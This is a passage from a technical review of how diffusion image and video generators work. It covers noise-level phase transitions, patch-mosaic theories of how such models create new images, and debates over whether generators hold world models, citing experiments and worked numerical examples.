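- At the lower one, noisy brown cats have become almost indistinguishable from noisy cats in general.
- At the upper one, noisy cats begin to overlap noticeably with noisy pictures of other things.

According to the theorem, for any noise level between the two, the denoised pictures have nearly the same distribution as pictures of all cats. Noise at these levels removes the information that the cat was brown but not that it was a cat. During generation, the image is therefore determined to be a cat in this range, before its colour is determined.

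The interval exists only if cats are closer to one another than to everything else. Its lower limit depends mainly on the logarithm of the largest distance between a brown cat group and any other cat group. Its upper limit depends mainly on the logarithm of the smallest distance between a cat group and a non-cat group. If these distances are 20 and 200, the interval is about ln 10, or 2.3, units of τ long.

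Li and Chen also applied the theorem repeatedly to groups nested within groups and found a series of noise levels at which the process returns ever broader groups. Generation runs in reverse, narrowing the options from, say, animals to cats to brown cats. The theorem locates the stable stretches between choices, but it does not show that each choice is quick or that photographs have this nested arrangement.

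### Forward-backward experiments and hierarchical data

*Forward-backward experiments*, like the one by Choi and colleagues, add noise to an image, denoise it, and compare the result with the original. Biroli and colleagues compared two images completed from the same intermediate point of one generation run. With a perfect score and a sampler that adds fresh noise, the two designs give the same average agreement, because the original is one of the images that denoising its noisy version could produce.

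In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) ran this experiment on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each class, using a diffusion model that received no class labels. They fed the original and denoised pictures to ConvNeXt, an image classifier, and measured how similar its activations were at each layer. Its early layers respond to local features, and its final outputs, the logits, are scores for each class.

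As the noise level rose, similarity declined smoothly in the early layers but dropped sharply between the logits about halfway through the noising process. Beyond that point, the early layers were the most similar. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears and, at a higher noise level, a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

The plotted similarity is the most common value at each noise level, which exaggerates the jump. If the share of pictures that have changed class rises gradually from 40% to 60%, the most common value can switch abruptly when the share passes 50%. But the switch still requires two distinct groups of outcomes, and gradual change within a single group would not produce it.

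To explain the pattern, Sclocchi and colleagues used the *random hierarchy model*, which generates artificial data. A class label produces a few high-level features, each of these produces several lower-level ones, and so on down to the individual inputs. The same feature can have several alternative sets of parts, but no two features share a set. An exact algorithm can compute the probability of every feature at any noise level. As the hierarchy gets deeper, the probability of recovering the class develops a sudden drop at one noise level, while the probabilities for low-level features still change smoothly.

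A much simpler rule shows how this can happen. Suppose that one can recover a feature whenever at least two of its three parts are recoverable. If each part is recoverable with probability p, the feature is recoverable with probability 3p² − 2p³. Repeating the calculation from one level to the next gives:

| Lowest-level parts | Three levels up | Seven levels up |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 34% | 2% |
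| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 66% | 98% |

Each level amplifies the difference from 50%. A small change at the bottom decides the class when there are seven levels but has a modest effect when there are three. How suddenly the class is decided in photographs would therefore depend on how many such levels they have, which nobody knows.

Related measurements suggest that different parts of a picture change together at the class transition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports a test that used CLIP to compare denoised versions of 344 starting images. At 60% to 70% of the noising process, changes were correlated across the whole picture and the overall response peaked. Physicists expect this near a phase transition, but the Gaussian cluster models do not predict correlations that grow this way.

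### Conditioning and long-range attention in transformers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a transformer settles the class at the noise levels where it most needs information from distant parts of the picture. They measured two gaps:

conditioning gap = |score without the prompt − score with the prompt|

locality gap = |score with full attention − score with attention limited to nearby patches|

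In DiT-XL, a transformer trained on ImageNet classes, both gaps were largest near t = 0.2. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, they were concentrated near pure noise. A violin prompt produced two peaks near t = 1 and a weaker one at lower noise, and these peaks might reflect several choices.

The gaps measure how strongly the prompt and distant patches affect the score, but not whether they determine the outcome. Forward-backward experiments agreed with the gaps for Stable Diffusion 3, which lost the original class only very close to t = 1. But DiT-XL lost it near t = 0.5, well above the peak of its gaps. In both models, the average error per pixel rose smoothly through the class change. Limiting attention to nearby patches made the class disappear at lower noise levels, and letting attention reach further moved the threshold back towards that of the full model.

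Zhang and colleagues also gave DiT-XL the class label for only part of a run. The model produced a recognisable golden retriever when the label was on between t = 0.2 and 0.7, and did much worse when it was on only outside that range. Among intervals 0.1 wide, those starting near 0.4 gave the fewest classification errors. Full attention was also most useful in an interval centred near 0.4. With limited attention throughout, the model drew several small dogs that merged into one another. This failure is also relevant to theories of how local denoisers compose new images.

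They attribute the mismatch in DiT-XL to the model using the label and distant patches at low noise levels where these are no longer necessary. But the label could still improve details after the class is settled. DiT-XL uses Ho's schedule, in which t = 0.2 corresponds to an s/a of about 0.7. This is within the range of 0.34 to 1.02 where Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that guidance improved DiT-XL/2's pictures most. The conditioning gap may therefore peak at the noise level where the label improves the picture, while the forward-backward threshold may mark the level where the class is lost.

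Zhang and colleagues also predict that stronger models will have critical windows at higher t, since Stable Diffusion 3 is the stronger of the two and its window is at higher t. Part of that difference comes from the schedules, because t = 0.5 in DiT-XL corresponds to about 0.77 on a straight-line schedule. Stable Diffusion 3 also generated larger pictures, in which a class can remain recognisable under heavier noise, as in the two-cluster example. The close match between the two gaps is suggestive, but it comes from two models and a few classes and prompts. A network that is unusually sensitive at some noise level might show a large gap there for any change.

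### How local networks start a pattern

In the two-cluster example, the score uses every pixel at once. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of its input and applies the same operation at every position. Ambrogioni (2026) worked out how these two constraints change the transition in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*.

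Near the featureless starting state, a network of this kind responds to a wave pattern with a wave of the same frequency k. For low frequencies, the wave grows or fades at the rate

λ(k) = −r − κ·k²

where r and κ are positive at first, so every wave fades. As the noise falls, r shrinks and the pull towards the featureless state weakens, which physicists call *softening*. Once r becomes negative, the broadest waves start to grow, and noise organises into large regions.

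Ambrogioni's simplest example has two training images, one all +1 and one all −1, and a network that processes 5 × 5 patches. The transition comes at τ of about ½·ln 26, or 1.6, the same as the two-cluster result for 25-pixel images. A network that processed a whole 80 × 80 image at once would reach the transition at τ of about 4.4, much earlier in generation. Because the local network cannot compare distant regions directly, some regions may begin to turn dark while others turn light.

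Trained convolutional networks showed similar behaviour. In a model trained on clothing pictures and in EDM2, the ImageNet U-Net from the guidance experiments, low-frequency waves softened at about the noise level where large patterns appeared. Ambrogioni then applied a short burst of guidance to EDM2, either at this critical noise level or at a random one, and generated 40 images for each of ten classes. Bursts at the critical level made the images match their class better in almost every case.

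The random bursts were spread evenly over the noise strength, so many probably fell in the noisiest part of the run. The comparison therefore shows that a burst at the critical level works better than average, but not that this level is the best. Ambrogioni also cautions that models working on latents may behave differently, because the theory assumes that the network treats every position alike.

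### Whether "phase transition" is meant literally

In physics, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. An image has a finite number of pixels, and a network's output changes continuously with its input, so Ambrogioni describes the changes in trained models as "finite cross-overs". Zhang and colleagues say they cannot measure the width of the critical window and do not know how it should scale with the size of the system.

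The analogy can still yield testable predictions. Theories of materials that pass through a transition at a finite speed predict that a slower passage leaves larger uniform regions. In Ambrogioni's 5 × 5 patch model, the size of the initial regions should vary with speed to the power −0.25, so passing ten times more slowly should make them 1.78 times as large. Simulations gave a power of −0.245 (95% interval −0.344 to −0.170). However, the simulations used much weaker noise and a much slower passage than ordinary generation, and Ambrogioni does not claim that the law holds for ordinary generation.

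The symmetric split is also a special case. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on data that lie on curved surfaces, where a new valley usually appears beside the existing one instead of the middle valley splitting in two. Two clusters of different sizes on a flat line behave the same way. The single valley drifts towards the larger cluster, and a second one opens later near the smaller.

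Gradual change can also come from many separate transitions. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) assigns a separate transition time to each pair of classes. With a thousand classes, these transitions could overlap so much that the average looks smooth. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (Garnier-Brun, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model with clusters inside clusters at every scale. In this model, the single transition becomes a cascade, and each run settles into ever smaller clusters over a wide range of noise levels.

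A smooth average is therefore weak evidence against sudden changes within individual runs, and the final images from those runs are more informative. If the data formed one normal distribution, final images generated from the same noisy image would spread around a single average, and the spread would widen steadily with the noise level. If each run instead settles into one of several distinct alternatives, the final images should form separate groups with few pictures in between. A classifier alone cannot distinguish these cases, because it assigns a definite label even to a picture halfway between a leopard and a wolf. To test for a phase transition in the physicists' sense, researchers would also have to repeat the experiment at several image sizes and check whether the change sharpens as the theory predicts.

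### Sudden choices and gradual frequencies

An image's class can be settled suddenly even though its frequencies emerge gradually. The pictures m and −m have the same power at every frequency, so a power spectrum can show when a pattern of that size becomes visible through the noise, but not which of the two pictures a run will produce.

The two-cluster example also shows how one process can contain both. As τ falls, the signal in each pixel grows smoothly relative to the noise. The log-odds that a noisy picture belongs to the cluster at m rather than −m are

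2·e^(−τ)·m·x

which adds up the evidence from all pixels. Each pixel contributes very little, but the total can go from nearly useless to nearly conclusive while the individual pixels still look like static.

Ho and colleagues observed that only large-scale features survive heavy noise, whereas Sclocchi and colleagues found that low-level features can survive it too. Some of the disagreement is about terms. An eye is a low-level part of a leopard, but it contains both low and high frequencies, and a coat's overall colour is a simple feature with a very low frequency. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore treats the frequency and hierarchical accounts as complementary.

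## The patch mosaic theory of how new images are composed

Diffusion models routinely produce images that are not in their training set, even though a network that minimised the training loss perfectly would only reproduce training images. One explanation is that small convolutional networks assemble new images from patches of training images, without representing a scene.

### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

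The best clean estimate is the average of all the images that could have produced the noisy picture x_t. A finite training set offers only n candidates, y_1 to y_n. Each gets a weight that depends on how much noise it would take to turn it into x_t:

w_i = exp(−|x_t − a·y_i|² / 2s²) / Σ_j exp(−|x_t − a·y_j|² / 2s²)

x̂_0 = Σ_i w_i·y_i

score = Σ_i w_i·(a·y_i − x_t) / s²

The first line is a softmax over the training set. The last line describes a pull towards every training image, shrunk by the factor a, in proportion to that image's weight. Moving closer to one image raises its weight, which strengthens its pull. As the noise falls, one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the run ends on a training image.

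Suppose pictures have four pixels and the training set contains one white picture, with every pixel at 1, and one black picture, with every pixel at −1. Let the noisy picture be (0.5, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2), with a = 0.6 and s = 0.8. The white picture has a weight of 0.87 and the black one 0.13, so the clean estimate is about 0.73 in all four pixels. A deterministic sampler that continues from here ends with four white pixels.

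Biroli and colleagues' collapse transition is this kind of copying. Real models mostly avoid it, so the score they learn must differ from the perfect one in a way that still produces sensible pictures.

### Giving each pixel its own weights

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is *locality*, which means that each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood in the input. The second is *equivariance*, which means that the network applies the same operation everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli then derive the best denoiser with these properties.

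With locality alone, every pixel p has its own set of weights, which depend only on the neighbourhood Ω_p around it:

w_i(p) ∝ exp(−|x_t(Ω_p) − a·y_i(Ω_p)|² / 2s²)

x̂_0(p) = Σ_i w_i(p)·y_i(p)

This is the *local score*, written as a clean estimate. Different parts of the picture can now move towards different training images, but each part can only copy what training images have at that same position. Equivariance removes this restriction. In the *equivariant local score*, the sum runs over all patches q of the right size, from every position in every training image:

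x̂_0(p) = Σ_q w_q(p) · (centre pixel of q)

Equivariance without locality would achieve little, since the model could then only produce shifted copies of whole training images.

In the four-pixel example, if each pixel's neighbourhood contains only that pixel, the clean estimates become 0.44, −0.09, 0.36 and 0.19. The run then ends with white, black, white, white, a picture that is not in the training set. Four independent patches allow 2⁴ = 16 outputs, of which 14 are new, and a hundred patches would allow about 10³⁰.

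Neighbourhoods in real networks overlap, so neighbouring pixels are not independent. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles, each pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. For the black and white training images and 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, every pixel then has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. The final image can contain a black stripe two pixels wide, because each pixel in the stripe has six black pixels among the nine in its neighbourhood, but it cannot contain a single black pixel on white, because the other eight are white. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a *locally consistent patch mosaic*.

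The edges of the picture complicate equivariance. Most convolutional networks surround the picture with zeros, which gives the network information about how close each pixel is to the border. The theory therefore matches edge patches only with edge patches, and corner patches only with corner patches. When Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on handwritten digits and wrapped the picture's edges around instead of adding zeros, the outputs looked more like texture and less like separate digits, as the theory predicted.

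### Shrinking neighbourhoods and extra limbs

The theory needs a neighbourhood size at every noise level. Kamb and Ganguli measured how strongly a trained network's output at the central pixel responded to each input pixel. The response covered a wide area near pure noise and shrank almost to a single 3 × 3 square by the end. To set the size, they compared the network's noise predictions with the theory's at several neighbourhood sizes and kept the best match. The theory does not predict the sizes, so it is not entirely independent of the networks it describes.

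Below t = 0.3, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide. Kamb and Ganguli use this to explain a familiar fault. Their models trained on clothing pictures sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. The theory produced the same mistakes from the same starting noise. When the neighbourhoods are this small, one part of the picture can become a sleeve without information about how many sleeves there are elsewhere.

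In *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute spatial inconsistency to nearly the opposite cause, excessive correlations between pixels that a network learns from a limited training set. To correct this, they compute the training loss on a random subset of pixels, leaving out as many as 98%. On 10,000 CelebA faces, where ordinary training became unstable, this lowered FID from 13.72 to 5.10. On ImageNet, FID fell only slightly, from 4.98 to 4.83.

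Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FID does not measure spatial consistency. In one of their examples, an unrealistic bulge on a head fades as they leave more pixels out of the loss. Their mathematical argument is less convincing, because it analyses pictures with missing pixels, whereas the method feeds the network complete noisy pictures. Averaged over random subsets, the new loss is a fixed fraction of the old one, so the ideal denoiser is the same and any benefit must come from how training proceeds. The two explanations may also apply to different faults, since a network could miscount sleeves because it lacks information from distant parts of the picture and still learn accidental correlations from a small dataset.

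### How well the theory predicts individual pictures

Kamb and Ganguli's theory predicts individual pictures, whereas most theories of diffusion models predict averages. To test it, they gave the theory and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two finished pictures pixel by pixel. They tested a U-Net without attention and a ResNet, here a small stack of convolutional layers that keeps the picture at full size. The table gives the median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how well a perfect denoiser, which only copies training images, predicts the same pictures.

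| Network | Pictures | Patch theory | Perfect denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet | Clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| U-Net | Clothing | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net | Handwritten digits | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | Faces | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with self-attention | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

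Elsewhere the paper gives 0.90 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and clothing, possibly from runs with fewer sampling steps. The score for copying is a useful baseline because pictures in these datasets resemble one another. On clothing, copying scores 0.80 for the U-Net, so the theory's score of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. The evidence is strongest on CIFAR-10, where the pictures vary most and the theory's score is more than double the baseline.

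For the U-Net's faces, the local score without equivariance did better than the equivariant version (0.90 against 0.85). The U-Net's neighbourhoods can grow to cover the whole picture, including the border, so the network has information about where each pixel is. That helps with faces, because eyes and mouths appear in much the same places throughout the dataset. The ResNet's neighbourhoods cannot exceed 17 × 17 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture, and its faces were less well structured.

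Self-attention breaks the assumption of locality, but the unmodified theory reached 0.77 for a U-Net with self-attention. Kamb and Ganguli sorted this network's images by eye into three groups. Some images were incoherent and closely matched the theory, while others were coherent but looked quite different from it. In the largest group, the network seemed to cut a recognisable object out of the theory's mosaic and smooth the background behind it. They leave a quantitative theory of attention to future work.

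In *Towards a mechanistic explanation of diffusion model generalization*, Niedoba and colleagues developed a similar patch-based denoiser at about the same time. It uses local neighbourhoods but not equivariance. Kamb and Ganguli say it predicted the outputs of trained networks less accurately because Niedoba and colleagues did not study purely convolutional networks, in which locality is strongest.

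### Locality from the data

The shrinking neighbourhood might come from the pictures and not from the network. Lukoianov and colleagues argue for this in *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*, from 2025. Zhao and colleagues outline the argument for a linear denoiser, whose estimate is a weighted sum of the noisy pixels. Let u_i be the principal components of the training pictures, and let SNR_i be the signal-to-noise ratio along component i. The influence of the noisy pixel q on the clean estimate at p is then

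influence(p, q) = (1/a) · Σ_i u_i(p)·u_i(q) · SNR_i / (SNR_i + 1)

Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, like close neighbours in a photograph. When the noise is strong (s²/a² = 10), the best linear estimate of one pixel gives its neighbour 88% as much weight as the pixel itself. When the noise is slight (s²/a² = 0.01), the neighbour gets less than 5% as much. The useful neighbourhood therefore shrinks as the noise falls, even though the calculation involves no convolutions. Under the same formula, distant pixels can also influence each other's estimates if they are strongly correlated in the training pictures.

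Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, credit Lukoianov and colleagues with a way to obtain the sizes and shapes of neighbourhoods from optimal linear denoising. In the original theory, these had to be measured in trained networks. But data statistics cannot explain novelty unless something also limits the denoiser, because an unrestricted denoiser trained on the same pictures would copy them, whatever their correlations.

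### Changing the architecture on the same data

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither locality nor data statistics is enough. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated pictures from the same starting noise:

| Change to the U-Net | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| None (three pooling layers, which shrink the grid) | Fairly realistic new faces |
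| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Heavily distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Edges that wrap around | Faces that ignore position |

The data never changed, so data statistics alone cannot explain the differences. Changing the number of pooling layers also changes the size of the neighbourhood, so those results fit the locality theory. The last two variants have the same maximum neighbourhood as the standard network but produce very different images.

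The result with wrapped edges is a weak objection to Kamb and Ganguli's theory, which includes the effect of borders. The result with fewer channels is a better objection, because the theory assumes that a network can compute the best local score, and a small network may not be able to. Levine and Weiss present these results as example pictures without numerical scores, and the training set of 1,000 faces is very small.

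Levine and Weiss also show that a network can produce new images without being local. A linear denoiser generates samples from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training images, so it doesn't need to copy any of them. They also trained fully connected networks, in which every output can depend on every pixel. The network with hidden layers of 1,000 units copied the training faces, but those with 500 or 100 produced new faces that lacked detail. Locality is therefore one of several restrictions that prevent copying. They conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when its restrictions suit its training images.

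### The largest neighbourhood that avoids copying

Hunt and colleagues extend the theory to any restriction on what each pixel's estimate can use. Their central result compares two quantities: the information that a noisy neighbourhood holds about the clean picture, and the logarithm of the number of training images, n. The model copies when

I(clean picture; noisy neighbourhood) > ln n

and generalises when the information is lower. The logarithm is the amount of information it takes to single out one training image. For 50,000 images this is about 15.6 bits, so a neighbourhood that carries more than that is enough to identify the image it came from. The boundary becomes exact only for large datasets and neighbourhoods.

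At high noise, each pixel contributes information roughly in proportion to a²/s², and a square neighbourhood of width L has L² pixels. Setting the total equal to ln n gives a critical width of

L_c ∝ (s/a) · √(ln n)

Halving s/a therefore halves the critical width. Adding training data has little effect. To double the width at the same noise level, a training set of 10,000 images would have to grow to 10¹⁶.

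The critical width is also close to the best width for removing noise. In an example with s/a = 1, a width of 7 pixels worked best. At 15 pixels, the denoiser restored a training image perfectly but did badly on a new one, and at 5 it did badly on both. Hunt and colleagues find that successful generation stays near this boundary throughout a run, which would explain why the neighbourhoods shrink.

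They also tested the local theory on U-Nets with self-attention and on diffusion transformers, and it predicted individual pictures with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93. A transformer has no built-in preference for nearby patches, so this supports the idea that locality can come from the data. But the match peaked after roughly 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then declined, so networks evidently go on to learn something the theory leaves out. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory omits the effects of architecture and the training process.

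### How agreement spreads across a picture

Even with small neighbourhoods, distant pixels can come to agree over many steps, as each region influences the next. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, calculated how fast this happens. Near pure noise, the equation for the picture reduces to the one that describes heat spreading through a metal plate. The correlation between two pixels at distance r is then

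ρ = exp(−r² / (4D·a²))

where D depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The distance over which pixels agree grows in proportion to a, the surviving share of the image. It doubles, for example, as a rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Late in the run the behaviour changes. Each patch moves straight to the nearest training patch, and hardly any new long-range agreement forms.

The distance over which pixels are correlated can grow even as the neighbourhoods shrink, because a neighbourhood is the area that affects a pixel within a single step, and the correlation builds up over all the steps so far.

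Neogi and Iqbal tested the formula on networks trained on the all-black and all-white images and on handwritten digits. If the formula is right, correlations measured at different times should fall on a single curve when plotted against r²/a². Early in the run they did, except at very short distances and, for the digits, at long ones. In the black and white case, the slope of the curve gave a D of about 25, the value expected for a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. This agreement confirms only the order of magnitude, because the paper's formulas differ by a factor of two between sections.

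In the black and white example, the distance over which pixels agree at the end of the run is proportional to the neighbourhood's width. A picture much wider than that distance will break up into separate black and white regions. Neogi and Iqbal found no sharp boundary between the spreading stage and the final one, whereas other physicists describe a sudden choice between classes.

### Combining things the model has not seen together

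The theories described so far cover models that receive no prompt, or at most a class label. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends locality to instructions. In a *local conditional score*, the estimate at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels and on the few instructions relevant to that pixel. If the instruction for the top left affects only the top left, a model can follow more instructions at once than it ever did in training.

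Bradley trained U-Nets on CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes with simple coloured shapes. The training pictures had one to three objects, and the models received their locations. Bradley then asked the models for more objects and used a classifier to check the results. The table shows the largest number of objects with which each model succeeded at least some of the time.

| How the model received locations | Ordinary U-Net | U-Net forced to be local |
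|---|---|---|
| A grid marking every object | 7 | – |
| A grid marking one object | 2 | 9 |
| A list of coordinates | 3 | 9 |

Only one of the ordinary networks, the one that managed seven objects, had learned to use mainly nearby instructions at high noise. The forced-local versions are better evidence, because only the architecture changed and the data stayed the same. However, success "at least some of the time" is a lenient standard. CLEVR objects also hardly interact, so a scene with nine of them is close to nine small independent pictures.

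Bradley found little of this in SDXL. When the prompt asked for a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right, the model's estimates at low noise depended mainly on nearby pixels. But removing a word from the prompt affected different positions almost equally, and the model rarely put all three animals in the right places.

Concepts such as "watercolour" affect the whole canvas, so Bradley also looked for separation among SDXL's activations. If concepts are independent there, each should shift the activations in its own direction, at right angles to the others. The cosine similarity between shifts, which is 0 at right angles, was 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts of the same kind, such as two animals, and 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts of different kinds. Similarity was therefore 1.4 to 1.6 times as high within a kind as between kinds, but the same ratio for pixels was already 1.42. The similarities are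 also well above zero, and Bradley notes that zero similarity is necessary but not sufficient for the theory to hold. Whether local mechanisms explain composition in large text-to-image models remains open, as Bradley acknowledges.

### How much composition needs no scene

Kamb and Ganguli's formula has no terms for objects, depth or light sources, yet it predicts a small convolutional model's new images of shirts and faces almost pixel by pixel. A plausible new image from such a model is therefore not evidence that the model represents a scene. Even the layout of a face can come from a table of which patches belong at which position.

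The theory predicts a network's outputs but does not describe its activations. At every step, its formula compares every neighbourhood with every patch in the training set. A network is far too small to store all those patches, so it must approximate the comparison with features of some kind. Those features could include outlines or even depth, since the theory shows only that the pictures can be explained without them.

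The result may not carry over to models like Stable Diffusion. The test pictures were mostly 32 pixels wide, so a neighbourhood of five pixels covered about a sixth of the width. In a picture 512 pixels wide, it would cover 1%, and it is hard to tell what such a small patch belongs to. Large models also work on latents, follow detailed prompts and train for much longer than the period in which the local theory fits transformers well.

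Attention matters most, because it carries information about layout between distant positions. When Zhang and colleagues limited it, they got merged dogs that resemble a mosaic, which suggests that the full model relies on distant information. Inconsistent vanishing points across a picture could still be a sign that large models process images partly locally, but other limits on precision would produce the same fault.

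The images that the local theory predicts badly may be the most useful for finding scene structure. In the CIFAR-10 model with attention, the main visible difference from the theory was a clear object in front of a smoother background. Chen and colleagues' probes read this distinction between object and background from Stable Diffusion's self-attention layers. Kamb and Ganguli compared only finished images, so they did not test whether their attention model's activations also distinguish the two. A probe could test this, with the theory's mosaic as a baseline for how much of the object's outline local patches already supply.

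## Whether scene structure amounts to a world model

Some researchers describe the depth and object outlines inside image generators as a *world model*. Others reserve the term for systems that predict what happens next, or for systems that have learned physical laws. Take a glass standing near the edge of a table. A network could have any of the following:

- a *scene map*, meaning internal quantities that track where the glass is and that the network uses to draw the picture
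- an *action model*, which predicts what will happen to the glass if someone pushes it
- a *general model*, whose predictions stay correct for glasses that are heavier or move faster than any in the training data

A network could have a scene map without either of the others, and an action model might work only for the kinds of push it saw in training. People who disagree about "world models" are often talking about different items on this list.

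### Where the definitions come from

The idea of a scene map draws heavily on research on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still use probes to decode the state of the board from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that a probe decoded a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board.

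The Stable Diffusion study follows the same plan, and two of its three researchers, Viégas and Wattenberg, also worked on Othello-GPT. But the Othello result goes further in one respect, because every move changes the board and the network's internal board has to change with it. A still picture contains no moves, and the denoising steps don't represent successive moments in the scene.

The action model comes from research on agents. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to predict how a game would continue after each of the player's actions, so that an agent could practise on the predictions instead of in the game. With k counting moments in time (not noise levels), such a model computes

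state at k + 1 = F(state at k, action at k)

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that these systems usually keep an explicit state of this kind and work in a loop with an agent, while video generators typically do neither.

Definitions of a general model also require it to be correct. The survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a physical world model as a digital engine that simulates real-world dynamics "according to intrinsic physical laws". In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) also expect a model that has learned a law to extrapolate correctly to situations outside its training data.

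### The case for a world model

Chen and colleagues ask whether Stable Diffusion only memorises superficial correlations between pixels and words or learns an underlying model of objects and how they are typically positioned. They present their probes and interventions as evidence that "neural networks learn to create world models in the context of image synthesis". Their claim is about scene maps, and their experiments do not examine how a scene would change over time.

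Gabeur and colleagues avoid the term "world model", but they make the broad claim that the ability to create pictures suggests "a deep, internalized comprehension of the visual world's underlying structures". Their evidence is Vision Banana, whose success suggests that the image generator it was built from had learned useful scene features, though not necessarily from making pictures.

In a 2024 report on its video generator Sora, OpenAI called video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for this view, which is that a model can't predict how a video continues unless it has learned how objects move, that things fall down, and how juice changes the colour of water. On this argument, successful prediction is a sign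 of understanding.

The argument is persuasive for a perfect predictor but weaker for an approximate one. A model can predict most falling objects well by imitating similar clips, and its loss may be low even if it gets unusual cases wrong. Similarly, a model of still images can rely partly on two-dimensional regularities instead of a scene map.

### Objections about still images

One objection is that finding scene properties in activations is weak evidence of a world model, since the finished picture contains them too. In reply, Chen and colleagues needed only a weighted sum of the activations to read these properties, and changing the activations moved the object. This evidence is stronger for an object's position in the frame than for its distance, which they changed in only a few example pictures.

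Another objection is that generators can compose new pictures from local patches without representing a scene. Defenders of the world-model view can reply that this theory works best for small networks without attention, and that it does not show what the activations contain.

Faulty shadows and vanishing points rule out a precise and consistently used 3D model, but not a rough one. A person may draw a street in bad perspective and still walk down it without trouble. It is harder to say how accurate a scene map has to be to count as a world model.

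The remaining objection is that a still-image generator has no dynamics. If a world model must predict change, a model that only turns captions into pictures doesn't qualify, and better depth probes can't change that. Image editors are a partial exception, because someone can give one a photograph of the glass and ask what it looks like after a push, so that the instruction serves as an action. But the editor draws only the end state, and it may have learned from captioned pictures what broken glass on a floor looks like without representing the fall.

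### Moving balls inside and outside the training range

Video models do produce change over time, so researchers can test whether they have learned the laws behind it. Kang and colleagues built two-dimensional worlds in which simple equations determine everything that happens. Each video shows a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball following a curved path under gravity. A diffusion transformer receives the first three frames and generates the rest of a 32-frame clip. It needs no action as input, because the starting state determines what follows.

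They trained the transformers from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos, with between 22 and 310 million weights in the main comparison. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and computed their velocities. For balls at constant speed, the average errors were:

| Model and training set | Starting values inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 310 million weights, 3 million videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |
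| 90 million weights, 3 million videos | – | 0.358 |
| 90 million weights, 300,000 videos | – | 0.328 |
| 90 million weights, 30,000 videos | – | 0.433 |

The program's own measurement error was 0.010, so the largest of these models was almost perfect inside the range. Outside it, the error was about 35 times as large, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it. For scale, the velocities in the follow-up experiments run from 1 to 4. The law in this test is simply that the velocity stays the same, so a model that had learned it would only need to copy the velocity visible in the first three frames.

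Further experiments suggest that the models instead reproduce motion close to what was in their training data. Kang and colleagues trained one model on slow balls (velocities of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), then showed it balls moving at medium speed. After the opening frames, the balls tended to slow down or speed up towards the velocities in the training set. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the two ranges, the model generated the missing speeds correctly in most cases.

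In another test, the training set contained only fast balls, half of them moving left because the researchers had mirrored the videos. When the model was shown a slow ball moving right, it sometimes reversed the ball's direction. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model imitates the most similar training cases, since a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a ball moving left than a fast ball moving right is.

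They also tested which features most affect similarity. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 test cases. From several such comparisons, they rank colour first, then size, velocity and shape. The behaviour resembles what the patch theory of image generation describes, but these models are transformers whose attention covers the whole video, so restricted neighbourhoods are not an obvious cause.

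### New combinations of familiar objects

The models did much better at recombining what they had seen. To test this, Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 combinations and reserved 10 for testing. People judged which generated videos broke physical laws.

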